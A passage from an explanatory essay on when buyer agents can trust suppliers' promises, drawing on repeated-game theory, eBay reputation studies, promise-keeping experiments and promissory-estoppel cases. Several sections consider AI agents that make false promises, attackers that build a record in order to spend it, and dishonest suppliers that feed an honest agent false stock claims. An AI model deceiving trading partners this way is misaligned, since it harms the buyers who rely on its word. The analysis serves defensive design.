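The requirement rises if the buyer can't be sure what happened. If the buyer accepts, half the time, the excuse that the carrier lost the parcel, the supplier has to expect eight more orders, a factor of about 0.89. Accepting no excuses also raises the requirement. If 5% of parcels really do go missing and the buyer leaves each time, honest suppliers lose customers through bad luck, and the minimum factor rises from 0.8 to about 0.84.

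Slow news of cheating does more damage. A supplier that can cheat on three orders in a row before anyone reacts needs a factor of about 0.93, or some 13 further orders, to have reason to keep its promises. Few buyers will place that many, but if buyers tell one another when a supplier doesn't ship, one order from each of 13 buyers protects them as well as 13 orders from the same buyer. The case for relying on reputation between strangers rests on this sharing of news.

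### Why the last order is dangerous

The sum also assumes that nobody knows which order will be the last. Suppose both sides know there will be exactly ten. The supplier has no reason to ship the tenth, so the buyer won't prepay it. Shipping the ninth then can't win the supplier any future business, so the buyer won't prepay that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, call the result "clearly and dramatically inefficient" and note that people in experiments do better.

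Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) observed this unravelling in an experiment. Students at New York University played Prisoner's Dilemmas of a known length, four or eight rounds, and changed partners after each game. Most sessions had 30 games. In the eight-round version with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% as players gained experience, while cooperation in the final rounds fell. Among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by about one round every ten games. This was too slow to reach the early rounds before the experiment ended. In the four-round version with the stronger temptation, first-round cooperation quickly fell to about 20%.

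People seem to anticipate this. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected of their partners. The answers were mostly accurate, and they differed between games with a known end and games without one. The backward argument also works only if players know the end quite precisely. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again.

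If a supplier knows that an order is the last, as in a closing-down sale or the final month of a contract, a buyer agent should treat it as a one-off, however good the supplier's record. It should also not announce that it is about to change suppliers while the supplier still owes it money.

### A small chance that the supplier would ship anyway

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the economists Kreps and Wilson (1982) found another way to avoid the backward argument's conclusion. They studied an established firm that faces a fixed series of would-be competitors. Fighting a competitor costs the firm money, so it would not fight the last one, and by the backward argument it would fight none of them. They then added a small chance that the firm enjoys fighting. This gives an ordinary firm a reason to fight early on, so that later rivals will take it for one that enjoys fighting. In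 their model, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten rounds remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explored the same idea in a companion paper.

The same reasoning applies to honesty as to toughness. Suppose two buyers will place one order each, and the first is 60% sure that the supplier is committed, meaning that it ships whatever the incentives. Otherwise it is an opportunist. If there were only one order, the buyer should refuse, because 60% is below the 77% threshold. With two orders, an opportunist has a reason to ship the first, because it wants the second buyer's $100. But it can't ship the first order every time. If it did, the second buyer would learn nothing from a delivery, would still be only 60% sure, and would refuse to pay.

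In equilibrium, the opportunist ships the first order 45% of the time. The first buyer's chance of delivery is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 78%, which makes prepaying worthwhile. A delivery raises the second buyer's belief that the seller is honest to 0.6/0.78, or 77%, exactly the threshold for prepaying, and that buyer pays 80% of the time. If the opportunist ships the first order, it earns $20 plus an 80% chance of $100, for an expected total of $100. It would also earn $100 by stealing at once, so it has no reason to prefer either.

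To prepay at the start, buyers need a minimum probability that the supplier is committed, and each extra order in the series multiplies that minimum by 0.77. If only one supplier in a hundred is committed, buyers can prepay as long as at least 18 orders remain, counting the current one. In a series of 30, even an opportunist always ships the first 12 orders if it is patient.

Buyers benefit from this, but they can't use those first 12 orders to identify committed suppliers, because opportunists behave identically. A dozen perfect deliveries therefore leave the chance that the supplier is committed at 1%. The next delivery is safe too, but only because so much business lies ahead. An agent that relies on the record when placing the thirtieth order will probably lose its money.

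Kreps and colleagues obtained a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma by assuming a small chance that one player always copies the other's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either side defects has a fixed upper limit, however long the series, so most rounds in a long series are cooperative. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

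Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, gave the most general version. A patient player meets a series of opponents who each play once and can see everything that happened before. If the opponents think there is any chance that the patient player is committed to the strategy it would most like to be bound to, it can earn nearly as much as if it were bound. But they had to modify the result for games in which the players take turns, such as prepayment. A supplier can't show that it ships until somebody has paid, so if no buyer goes first, nobody can ever tell an honest newcomer from a cheat.

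### A price can be too low

The supplier in the running example has something to lose because it makes $20 on each order. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built a theory on this kind of margin. They imagined a market without courts in which every customer instantly learns of any cheating and never returns. Even there, firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose exceed what they could gain by cheating once. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, a firm earns nothing on future sales, so losing them is no punishment.

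The lowest price that achieves this is the quality-assuring price. In the example, the supplier saves $80 by not shipping, whatever it charges, so the price must be at least $80 divided by the discount factor. That is $100 at a factor of 0.8, about $89 at 0.9, and $133 at 0.6. The last is more than the goods are worth to the buyer, so at that factor no price works for both sides.

Suppose a similar supplier offers the goods for $85. A buyer that looks only at its own side of the deal sees an improvement, because it risks less and gains more, and its reliance threshold drops from 77% to 65%. But the supplier now makes only $5 an order, so it needs 16 further orders, rather than four, to make shipping worthwhile. Klein and Leffler's customers refuse such a price because they know the supplier would gain more by cheating. A real buyer can't be so sure, since a supplier with costs of $60 could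 sell at $85 and still have plenty to lose, but an unexplained discount is a reason to ask for payment on delivery.

Prices above cost attract competitors. Klein and Leffler argued that if nobody can undercut, firms use up the extra profit on spending they can't recover if they lose their customers, such as a shop sign, a carpet cut to fit the shop or a celebrity endorsement. A buyer who sees such spending can infer that the firm expects many future sales.

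The theory has a limit, because a firm that decides to cheat will sell as much as it can before the news spreads. Klein and Leffler estimated that, with 5% interest between purchases, a high enough price still deters cheating as long as cheating lets the firm expand its sales by no more than 20 times its normal output. They were considering firms that make shoddy goods, which still cost something to produce. They thought the mechanism would fail for a product like money, which costs almost nothing to print. A supplier that ships nothing is in much the same position as the printer of money, and if its agent can answer every enquiry at once, it may be able to take far more than 20 times its usual orders in an afternoon.

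### What eBay sellers earned from their records

On the auction site eBay, buyers normally paid first and relied on strangers to post the goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good record was worth. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Over 12 weeks he sold matched pairs of batches of cards, one batch under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history. A random draw decided which batch he sold under his own name. Random assignment avoided a weakness of earlier studies, in which sellers with better records might also have had better goods or descriptions.

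Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established seller about 8% more. He sold 63% of his batches, compared with 56% for the newcomers. The price estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 17%, and some of the difference may come from old customers who knew the dealer personally. It still allows a rough check on the theory. The premium on a typical $15 batch was $1.23, so taking the money and keeping the cards would have gained him about as much as a dozen future premiums. Swanson usually listed dozens of items a week, so if one theft had ruined his name, he would clearly have lost more than he gained.

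But one theft might not have ruined it. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings, complaining that goods were not as described, and compared them with new sellers who had none. Across 35 pairs, they found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts without any history, so buyers may have discounted them. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers didn't see the complaints, because eBay's listings at the time showed only positives minus negatives, and buyers had to click through for the details.

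Those buyers were missing useful information. Resnick and colleagues looked at a day of eBay sales in 1999 by sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings. Among sellers with no previous neutral or negative rating, 0.71% of sales led to one, compared with 2.5% among sellers who had exactly one. An agent can read every rating in a second, so it should not ignore that difference.

The agent does need to compare a seller's ratings with the right baseline, because eBay ratings were very generous. Sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time, so a seller with 97% positive ratings sounds excellent but has three times the usual share of complaints. Only about half of buyers left any feedback, and some may have praised sellers out of politeness but kept disappointment to themselves. Ten positive ratings from 20 orders could therefore mean that the seller delivered all 20 or, at worst,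 only ten.

### Traders who shared news

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, had to trust distant agents with their goods. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that they managed this through a coalition. Members shared news about agents, and all of them refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

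Greif explains why a merchant who has lost nothing would still join a boycott, using the same calculation as in the repeated prepayment deal. An agent whom everyone else shuns has little future income to lose by cheating, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Hiring an agent with a clean record is cheaper, so merchants keep to the boycott without anyone enforcing it.

Historians dispute whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that none of Greif's examples shows it at work and that the traders used the courts to enforce their agreements, though they accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates. Greif replies in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than 1% of the content of the surviving documents concerns legal activity of any kind. That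 figure is weak evidence that courts didn't matter, since they can deter cheating even if letters rarely mention them. It is probably safer to use the coalition as a model of how shared news could work than as proof that shared news worked without help from the law.

A community too large to rely on gossip can keep a register instead. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1990 that private judges at the medieval Champagne fairs served as one. In their model, a trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether a prospective partner has an unpaid judgment against him. The judge cannot seize anything, but a cheat must pay what he owes to keep trading. Agents could query such a register before every deal at almost no cost. However, the register is only as reliable as the link between a name and whoever is behind it, and agents can change names easily.

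### Turning a record into a probability

A supplier that has kept 19 promises out of 20 has a success rate of 95%, but that is too high an estimate for the next one. Three out of three is not a 100% chance. The standard correction is to start with a few imaginary deals that represent what the buyer knows about suppliers in general, add the real ones and take the share that the supplier kept. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial estimate. If the buyer starts with *a* kept and *b* broken promises and then observes *k* kept out of *n*, its estimate is

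*p* = (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

A buyer that thinks 60% of such suppliers would ship might start its count with five imaginary deals, three kept and two broken. After the supplier keeps 19 of 20 real deals, the buyer's estimate is 22/25, or 88%, and prepaying $100 earns it an average of $14.40. The number of imaginary deals to use depends on how much the buyer thinks suppliers vary. A buyer that knows nothing commonly starts with one kept and one broken, which would give an estimate of 20/22, or 91%. The choice matters little for a record of this length but a lot for a short one.

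The formula treats all promises as equally hard to keep. A supplier that shipped 20 orders of $10 showed that it has goods and can post them, but it never had more than about $8 to gain by cheating. One crude correction is to weight each past deal by its price divided by the price of the present deal, so that 20 deals at $10 count as two when the new order is $100. The table shows the results for a buyer that starts with a count of three kept promises and two broken ones and needs a 77% chance that the supplier will deliver.

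| Record | Estimated chance of shipping | Prepay $100? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | No |
| 3 out of 3, at $100 each | 75% | No |
| 4 out of 4, at $100 each | 78% | Barely |
| 19 out of 20, at $100 each | 88% | Yes |
| 19 out of 20, at $50 each | 83% | Yes |
| 19 out of 20, at $10 each | 70% | No |

A buyer with data on many suppliers should estimate how price affects the strength of the evidence instead of assuming that evidence shrinks in proportion to price, which no theorem proves. It should also give less weight to old deals, especially if the supplier has since changed owners or switched the model its agent runs on.

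### Building a record in order to spend it

A patient attacker can exploit any such formula. Suppose it ships 200 orders of $10 and makes $2 on each. It then asks for $1,000 in advance for goods worth $1,300, and disappears with the money. By the unweighted count, its chance of shipping appeared to be 203/205, or 99%. It also made a $400 profit while building that record.

Weighting deals by price stops that particular theft, because the 200 small deals count as only two against a $1,000 order, which gives an estimate of 71%. But they count as 20 against a $100 order, which gives an estimate of 92%. The attacker can then accept a hundred $100 orders on the same day from buyers who don't know about one another.

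The usual reply is to cap what a buyer will prepay according to the largest promise the supplier has kept, and to raise the cap slowly, because a fast rise gives a dishonest supplier a reason to wait and steal more. Suppose a supplier means to steal eventually, has a discount factor of 0.6, and could steal the first $10 payment now. If the cap doubles after each delivery, shipping brings it $2 today and the chance to steal $20 next time, which is worth $12 now. That total of $14 is more than $10, so it ships, and it keeps shipping as long as the cap keeps doubling. If the cap rises by only a fifth, shipping brings $2 plus the present value of $12, or $9.20 in all, so the supplier steals the first payment and the buyer loses only $10 before learning that it is dishonest.

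A more patient attacker will wait out even a slow rise in the cap. The cap therefore has to stop at a level where the supplier's future profits are worth more than everything it could take from all its buyers at once. A single buyer agent can limit its own exposure, but it usually can't see how much the supplier owes to others, so only a platform or payment provider that handles all the orders can apply this cap.

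Caps are hard on honest newcomers, which have to complete a series of small orders before anyone trusts them with a large one. A deposit helps somewhat. With no record, the supplier in the table has an estimated 60% chance of shipping, which is too low to justify paying $100 in advance but high enough to justify a $20 deposit. The supplier would then want to see the buyer's record, because the buyer would still owe the rest.

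## The view that giving one's word matters in itself

People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them and nobody could punish them. If suppliers' agents do the same, "I will ship tomorrow" is evidence that a supplier will ship, even if it is a newcomer with no record, and a buyer that ignores it will turn away honest newcomers. Game theorists, by contrast, would give a newcomer's word no weight in a one-off prepaid sale.

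### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the effect of promises on anonymous pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One player, the truster, could opt out, which gave each player $5, or rely on the other, the partner. The partner could then take $14 and leave the truster nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the truster $12 unless it came up 1. Because of the die, a truster who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky. Each pair played only once, so partners had no future dealings to protect.

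Without notes, 44% of partners chose to roll. When partners could first write the truster a note, 67% did. In a second version, in which staying out paid each player $7, notes from partners raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Notes from trusters to partners didn't raise the rate, so contact alone can't explain the increase.

Across both versions, 79% of the partners who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. In the second version, relying on a partner was worthwhile for a truster only if the chance of a roll was at least 70%. The rate was 83% after a promise and 16% without one, so trusters would have done well to rely on partners who promised and not on the others.

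These figures can be used in the Bayesian calculation. Of the partners who rolled, 73% had promised to (*k*), as had 26% of those who took the $14 (*b*). The ratio is nearly three, above the 2.2 that the buyer in the prepayment example needs. In Charness's earlier Prisoner's Dilemma the ratio was about one. One difference is that his players ticked a ready-made message, while these partners wrote their own. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) let partners send only a bare, standard promise, and people behaved much as they did without messages. The temptation was also small, since a partner gained $4 on top of $10 by breaking a promise, whereas the supplier gains $80 on top of $20.

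Communication raised cooperation in many other experiments too. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average increase of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The increase was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which are what agents mostly exchange. *Institutions and cooperation*, a larger meta-analysis, also found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than the other features it compared. Both meta-analyses cover communication in general, which includes more than promises.

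### Guilt, duty or selection

Why people keep their promises matters here because an AI agent may lack whatever makes them do it.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than those others expect. Suppose the partner thinks the truster is *τ* sure of a roll. The truster then expects 10*τ* dollars on average, and a partner who takes the $14 lets the truster down by that amount. If each dollar of disappointment feels as bad to the partner as losing *γ* dollars, the partner rolls when

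14 − 10*γτ* < 10, which means *γτ* > 0.4

A partner with a *γ* of 0.6 who thinks the truster is 50% sure of a roll takes the money, but rolls if a promise raises that figure to 80%. On this account, a promise works only if the promisor thinks the other side believed it. A buyer that tells a human supplier "we give your assurances no weight" may therefore make the supplier less likely to ship.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tried to separate guilt of this kind from a preference for keeping one's word. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if the computer picked them to decide. The computer then picked one decider from each pair and gave half of the deciders a new recipient. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, but recipients didn't know. A decider could therefore face a recipient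 who expected a roll because someone else had promised it.

Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they kept their original recipient. After a switch, they rolled 54% of the time for recipients who had received a promise from someone else, and 52% of the time for those who had received none. Yet they thought that recipients with a promise expected nearly as much after a switch as they did without a switch. Guilt at disappointing people can't easily explain the drop from 73% to 54%, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) also lists three motives, one of which is a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other side expects. The later experiment with bare promises mainly favoured guilt, though, and both motives are probably real.

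The students in Vanberg's experiment felt little need to honour a promise that a stranger had made. This could be a problem for buyers, because in many firms one agent will make the promise and another agent, or a warehouse crew, will have to carry it out. Colleagues may feel more bound by a promise made in their firm's name, but a buyer should still prefer a promise from whoever controls the shipment.

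A third explanation is selection. Cooperative people may be more willing to promise, or easier to recognise once they talk. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74% of the increase to players recognising what type of person they faced. Selection can't fully explain the Santa Barbara experiment's results, because the partners came from the same pool of students in both conditions, yet 57% rolled with notes and 34% without.

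A software agent may feel no guilt about breaking a promise. If guilt aversion is the whole explanation, *γ* is then zero, the agent always prefers $14 to $10, and its promise is worthless even when everyone believes it. A preference for keeping one's word doesn't require feelings, since a rule that the agent reliably follows would have the same effect. But if that preference is equivalent to a fixed cost of, say, $30 for breaking a promise, the agent will keep its word when it could gain $4 by breaking it, but not when it could gain $80. Selection works only if agents that would cheat are reluctant to promise, and an agent indifferent to lying would not be reluctant. Only tests on the models, which a later section covers, can show which case is closest.

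### Larger stakes and promises on request

In *A Public Dilemma*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006) studied 69 episodes of a Dutch television show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a pot of money. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The median pot was €1,683, more than the median monthly income.

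According to *Promises and cooperation* (2010), the published article on the show, 40% of players volunteered a promise to share, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to share than the others. In the earlier paper, 19 of the 20 players whom the presenter asked outright said they would share, but their answers did not predict whether they did. People seem reluctant to volunteer a lie but willing to tell one when pressed. Players who broke their word did so on prime-time television, which weakens the show as evidence for the force of a promise. Belot and colleagues suspected that reputation explained much of the sharing.

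*The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) gives a reason to think it may be worthwhile for a buyer agent to ask, "do you promise to ship tomorrow?" In the study, 3,003 Americans played a game modelled on a supply chain. Five people act in turn, and each can stop the chain for a private gain or pass it on. If all five pass, each earns 30 points, worth £1.50. Depending on the group, players had to send the person before them a promise to pass or to stop, could send one for free, could send one for a fee, or couldn't send one at all. The last column below is *k* divided by *b*, calculated from the paper's figures.

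| Rule for promises | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | *k*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 81% | 78% | 1.6 |
| Optional and free | 60% | 81% | 2.4 |
| Optional, with a fee | 27% | 82% | 3.3 |

People kept compulsory promises about as often as voluntary ones. Compulsion also improved behaviour: 69% of players passed, compared with 61% when nobody could promise, while the optional schemes made no clear difference. But compulsory promises were less useful for predicting who would pass, because most of the players who wouldn't pass promised too. A buyer that demands a promise from every supplier may therefore get somewhat better conduct but learn less about which suppliers will keep their word. The experiment doesn't show how well people keep promises when they are really tempted to break them, because only the last two players could profit by stopping a chain that everyone else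 would complete.

In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered online workers a small payment, or a larger one if they promised to return part of it later. When the time came, the workers learned that nobody would make them pay. Among those who had typed "I promise" for 15 cents, 95% gave back the promised 5 cents, compared with 33% in a group that could return money but had promised nothing. Stakes do seem to matter, since in a second study the rate was 98% when the promise was to return 10 cents and 89% when it was to return $1. It's hard to say how far it would fall at $80. Other participants guessed, on average, that 58% of people had kept the 5-cent promise, so they were as pessimistic about strangers as the people in Dunning's trust experiments.

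The wording of a promise may also help predict whether it will be kept. In *Malleable Lies*, a study of another high-stakes game show, players who made conditional or implied statements about cooperating were less likely to cooperate. Such statements let a player take the money and still claim not to have lied. Similarly, a supplier that says "We always aim for next-day dispatch" can dispatch late and claim not to have lied. But a supplier may hedge because it doesn't know what is in stock, whereas every contestant on the show was able to share. The buyer should ask why the supplier hedged before trusting it less.

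### An agent that will not promise falsely

The case for trusting promises could be much stronger for AI agents than for people. Training might ensure that an agent promises only what it intends and is able to do, and then keeps its word whatever it could gain by backing out. For such an agent, *b* would be zero, and its promise would be enough whether the order was for $100 or $1 million. It would ship the last order in a series as faithfully as the first, and it would need neither a record nor a bond. Two such agents in Farrell and Rabin's joint project could promise each other high effort and earn 7 points each instead of 6.

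These agents could trade with one another without paying for bonds, inspections or lawyers. In the running example, every prepaid deal creates $50 of value, which the buyer and supplier lose whenever distrust stops the deal. Honest suppliers would benefit most, because they could make the binding promises that Schelling thought they would want to make.

Even imperfect training can be enough for a buyer to prepay. If the buyer starts out 60% sure that the supplier will ship, training only has to stop just over 55% of would-be breakers from promising. It matters more that reliability doesn't fall as the temptation grows, the way it did among Woike and Kanngiesser's workers.

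Such a population would also attract thieves. If every buyer prepays on a promise, an honest supplier makes $20 an order and a thief makes $100. Buyers still profit on average until about 23% of promises are false, so thieves can multiply for a long time before buyers have reason to change their policy. The arrangement seems best suited to a closed group, such as firms that have agreed which agents to use and can keep others out.

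Developers say that they train for honesty. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The announcement treats honesty as part of ethics, which should generally take priority over helpfulness when the two conflict. It describes helpfulness as benefiting the operators and users that Claude deals with, but it doesn't limit honesty to them. The natural reading is that a Claude agent selling for a supplier shouldn't make the buyer a false promise, even if the supplier would like it to. Anthropic also warns of a gap "between intention and reality", and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

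OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, likewise says that the models in use don't yet fully match it. It contains some rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and many defaults that developers or users can change. This matters to a buyer because the supplier is usually the firm instructing the other agent, and can switch off honesty towards outsiders if it is only a default.

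### A liar can claim the same training

One objection is that the buyer can't see how the other agent was trained. A thief's agent will claim to run on a model that does not make false promises as easily as it will promise to ship tomorrow. That claim is also cheap talk, so it doesn't change *b* unless the buyer has some proof of which model the agent runs on, a problem of identity discussed later.

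A buyer that doesn't know whether a particular agent would lie can still use what it knows about agents in general, but this helps less when suppliers choose their agents. If half of the suppliers that wouldn't ship use agents that refuse to promise falsely, a promise raises the buyer's confidence that the supplier will ship from 60% to 75%, almost enough to prepay. But a supplier that plans to steal will choose an agent that lies, so training agents to be honest will mostly stop careless suppliers and half-hearted cheats. If it prevents false promises from only a quarter of the suppliers that wouldn't ship, the buyer's confidence reaches 67%, which is too low.

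Proof of the model wouldn't be enough either, because the agent doesn't handle the goods itself. A dishonest supplier can tell an honest agent that the goods are ready, and the agent will sincerely promise to ship them. The agent could guard against this by promising only what it has checked or controls, and otherwise writing something like "the supplier tells me the goods are ready, but I have not seen the stock records". The buyer would then know that it was relying on the supplier's honesty, not the agent's.

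### The buyer's own promises

A buyer agent makes promises too, so it needs a policy on whether to keep them when the supplier has broken its own. Often this is simple because the buyer's promise was conditional. If it paid a $20 deposit and promised the other $80 on delivery, it doesn't owe the $80 when the goods don't arrive.

The hard case is an unconditional promise. Suppose the supplier delivers one order, for which the buyer still owes $80, and then keeps the $20 deposit on a second order without shipping it. The buyer still has reason to pay the $80, though it will be tempted to pay nothing. It received the first order, and by Ronquist's definition of a promise only the supplier can release it from paying. It also has practical reasons to pay. Other suppliers may see only that the buyer didn't pay, and can't easily tell retaliation from theft. The buyer may also be wrong about the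 second order, since parcels get lost, and two agents that answer every apparent breach with their own could keep retaliating for a long time over one lost parcel.

An agent that always pays people who cheat it is an attractive target, but the buyer can punish the supplier without breaking its word. It can refuse further deals, tell other buyers what happened and demand its deposit back. If the contract or the law lets it deduct the $20 from what it owes, it can do so and tell the supplier. It should not write that the payment is on its way when it isn't. It can also avoid the problem by stating conditions in advance, for example that it will pay for each order only if the supplier has no other delivery overdue.

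An agent can be wary without being dishonest. A buyer, for example, can decline to prepay, ask for proof of stock or keep its highest price to itself. Inventing a rival offer, or promising to pay a balance when it doesn't intend to, wouldn't protect it any better against a supplier that doesn't ship.

A reputation for honesty even makes it easier to be cautious. A supplier will accept a small deposit only from a buyer it trusts to pay the rest, so a buyer with a history of unpaid balances will have to pay in full in advance or go without.

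## The view that the law protects those who reasonably rely on a promise

A buyer that trusts a supplier's promise may still get its money back in court if the supplier doesn't ship. The more of its loss the buyer can expect to recover, the less certain it needs to be that the supplier will ship. So a lawyer would want to know who bears the loss before deciding how much a promise should count.

In principle, the buyer in the prepayment example has a strong legal claim if nothing arrives, because it paid $100 in return for a promise to ship, which is an ordinary contract. But courts don't normally enforce promises such as "we will hold this price until Friday" or "the next order is yours" if nothing was given in return. The main American exception is promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding because someone reasonably relied on it.

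### How reliance makes a promise binding

In 1840, a man in Alabama wrote to his brother's widow and offered her a place to raise her family if she came to live near him. She gave up her home and moved about sixty miles with her children. About two years later he turned her out. The state's highest court held that he had promised a gift and owed her nothing, although the judge who wrote the opinion thought the trouble she had gone to should have bound him. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a collection for law students, includes the case alongside later cases that courts decided differently.

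Courts treated churches better, often holding a parishioner to a $100 pledge towards a meetinghouse once the church had begun building. The contract scholar Samuel Williston coined the term "promissory estoppel" in 1920 to describe such decisions. American courts now usually take the rule from section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law.

Section 90 applies when someone makes a promise that they should reasonably expect the other side to act on, and the other side does something, or holds back from doing something, because of it. The promise is binding if a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it, and the court may limit the remedy "as justice requires". According to the official comments, whether enforcement is needed to avoid injustice may depend on how reasonable and substantial the reliance was, and on how formally the promisor made the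 promise.

The Restatement defines a promise partly by what the listener is justified in understanding, so a court may not need to decide whether a language model can intend anything. Conduct can also amount to a promise. In Harvey v. Dow (2008), parents in Maine had spoken vaguely of leaving land to their daughter. The father got a building permit and helped her build a $200,000 house on part of the land. The state's highest court held that his conduct could imply a promise to give her that site. By the same reasoning, a supplier's agent that reserves stock and sends a collection code may have promised the goods without writing "I promise".

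### Prices that a buyer has already used

Building contractors have to use a subcontractor's price in their own bids before they can accept it, and agents will often face the same problem. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co* (1958), decided by the Supreme Court of California, the contractor William Drennan had to submit a bid for a school by 8 p.m. one day in July 1955. Between 50 and 75 subcontractors telephoned prices to his office that day. Star Paving made the lowest offer for the paving, $7,131.60. Drennan's secretary had the caller repeat the figure while Drennan listened on an extension. He used it in a total bid of $317,385 and won the job.

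The next morning, Drennan stopped at Star Paving's office, where an engineer told him that the price was a mistake. The firm refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After several months of looking, he hired another company for $10,948.60 and sued Star Paving for the difference.

The two sides had no contract because Star Paving withdrew its bid before Drennan accepted it. The court nevertheless upheld an award of $3,817. It treated the bid as a promise to do the work at that price, and inferred a second promise not to withdraw the bid before Drennan had a chance to accept. Star Paving wanted Drennan to use its price so that it would win the work, and once he had used it, he was committed to building the school for the sum in his own bid.

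The court also said that such a claim would fail if the bidder had stated that it could withdraw its price at any time. The claim would fail too if the contractor delayed accepting in the hope of a better price, reopened the bargaining, or had reason to think the bid was mistaken. Drennan had no reason to suspect a mistake, because the highest and lowest paving bids in that area usually differed by 160%.

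A federal appeals court in New York had taken the opposite view in James Baird v. Gimbel (1933), which Open Casebook reprints. An employee of Gimbel, a merchant, underestimated by about half how much linoleum a public building needed. Gimbel sent its price to 20 or 30 contractors, then discovered the mistake and withdrew the offer by telegram. The telegram reached Baird a few hours after it had used the price in its own bid. Judge Learned Hand held that promissory estoppel was meant for gifts, and that an offer of a bargain binds nobody until the other side accepts it. He pointed out that the contractors could have insisted on a contract before using the figures, and saw no justice in straining to help "those who do not protect themselves".

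American courts have mostly followed Drennan since. But Hand's objection may be stronger when agents are bidding. The contractor in Drennan could hardly have negotiated 75 conditional contracts by telephone in a day. An agent could offer every bidder a contract that takes effect if the agent's principal wins the job, and have the answers within minutes, so a court might reasonably ask why it didn't.

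Suppose the buyer agent gets a $100 quote and, before accepting it, promises the goods to its own customer for $130. The supplier then withdraws, and the next cheapest supplier charges $150. The buyer loses $20 on an order that should have made it $30. It could claim the $50 difference under the rule in Drennan and still make its $30, but it would recover nothing under the rule in Baird.

American buyers of goods have a simpler protection. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a merchant that promises in a signed record to hold an offer open can't withdraw it during the stated period, up to three months. The buyer needn't pay for this or prove that it relied on the offer. An agent that wants to rely on a price should ask for "we will hold this price until Friday" in writing, with the supplier's electronic signature.

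### Promises made while a deal is still open

Parties to a negotiation often encourage each other to prepare for a deal they haven't yet made. The best-known example is Hoffman v. Red Owl (1965), a Wisconsin case that is the basis for an illustration in the Restatement. A baker wanted to open a supermarket, and a franchisor told him that $18,000 would be enough. On the franchisor's advice, he bought a small grocery in another town to gain experience, sold it at a loss, and then sold his bakery at a loss too. The franchisor had assured him that "everything is ready to go". It then asked for considerably more than $18,000, and the talks collapsed.

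The two sides had left too many details open to have made a contract. In the Restatement's version, the baker recovers his moving and temporary living expenses and his losses on the two sales, but not the profits of the supermarket he never opened. Lawyers call this award reliance damages, as distinct from expectation damages, which give the promisee the value of what it was promised.

A New Jersey appeals court took a similar approach in Pop's Cones v. Resorts International (1998). The president of a frozen yogurt business was negotiating to move it into a casino hotel, and told the hotel's representative that she had until October 1 to renew her lease. He replied that they were "95% there" and told her to "pack up the Margate store and plan on moving". She gave up the lease. In December, two months after the renewal deadline, the hotel sent written terms with a statement that they weren't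 binding, and in January it withdrew. The court held that a jury should decide whether she had reasonably relied on the assurances, even though the parties had never agreed on the rent.

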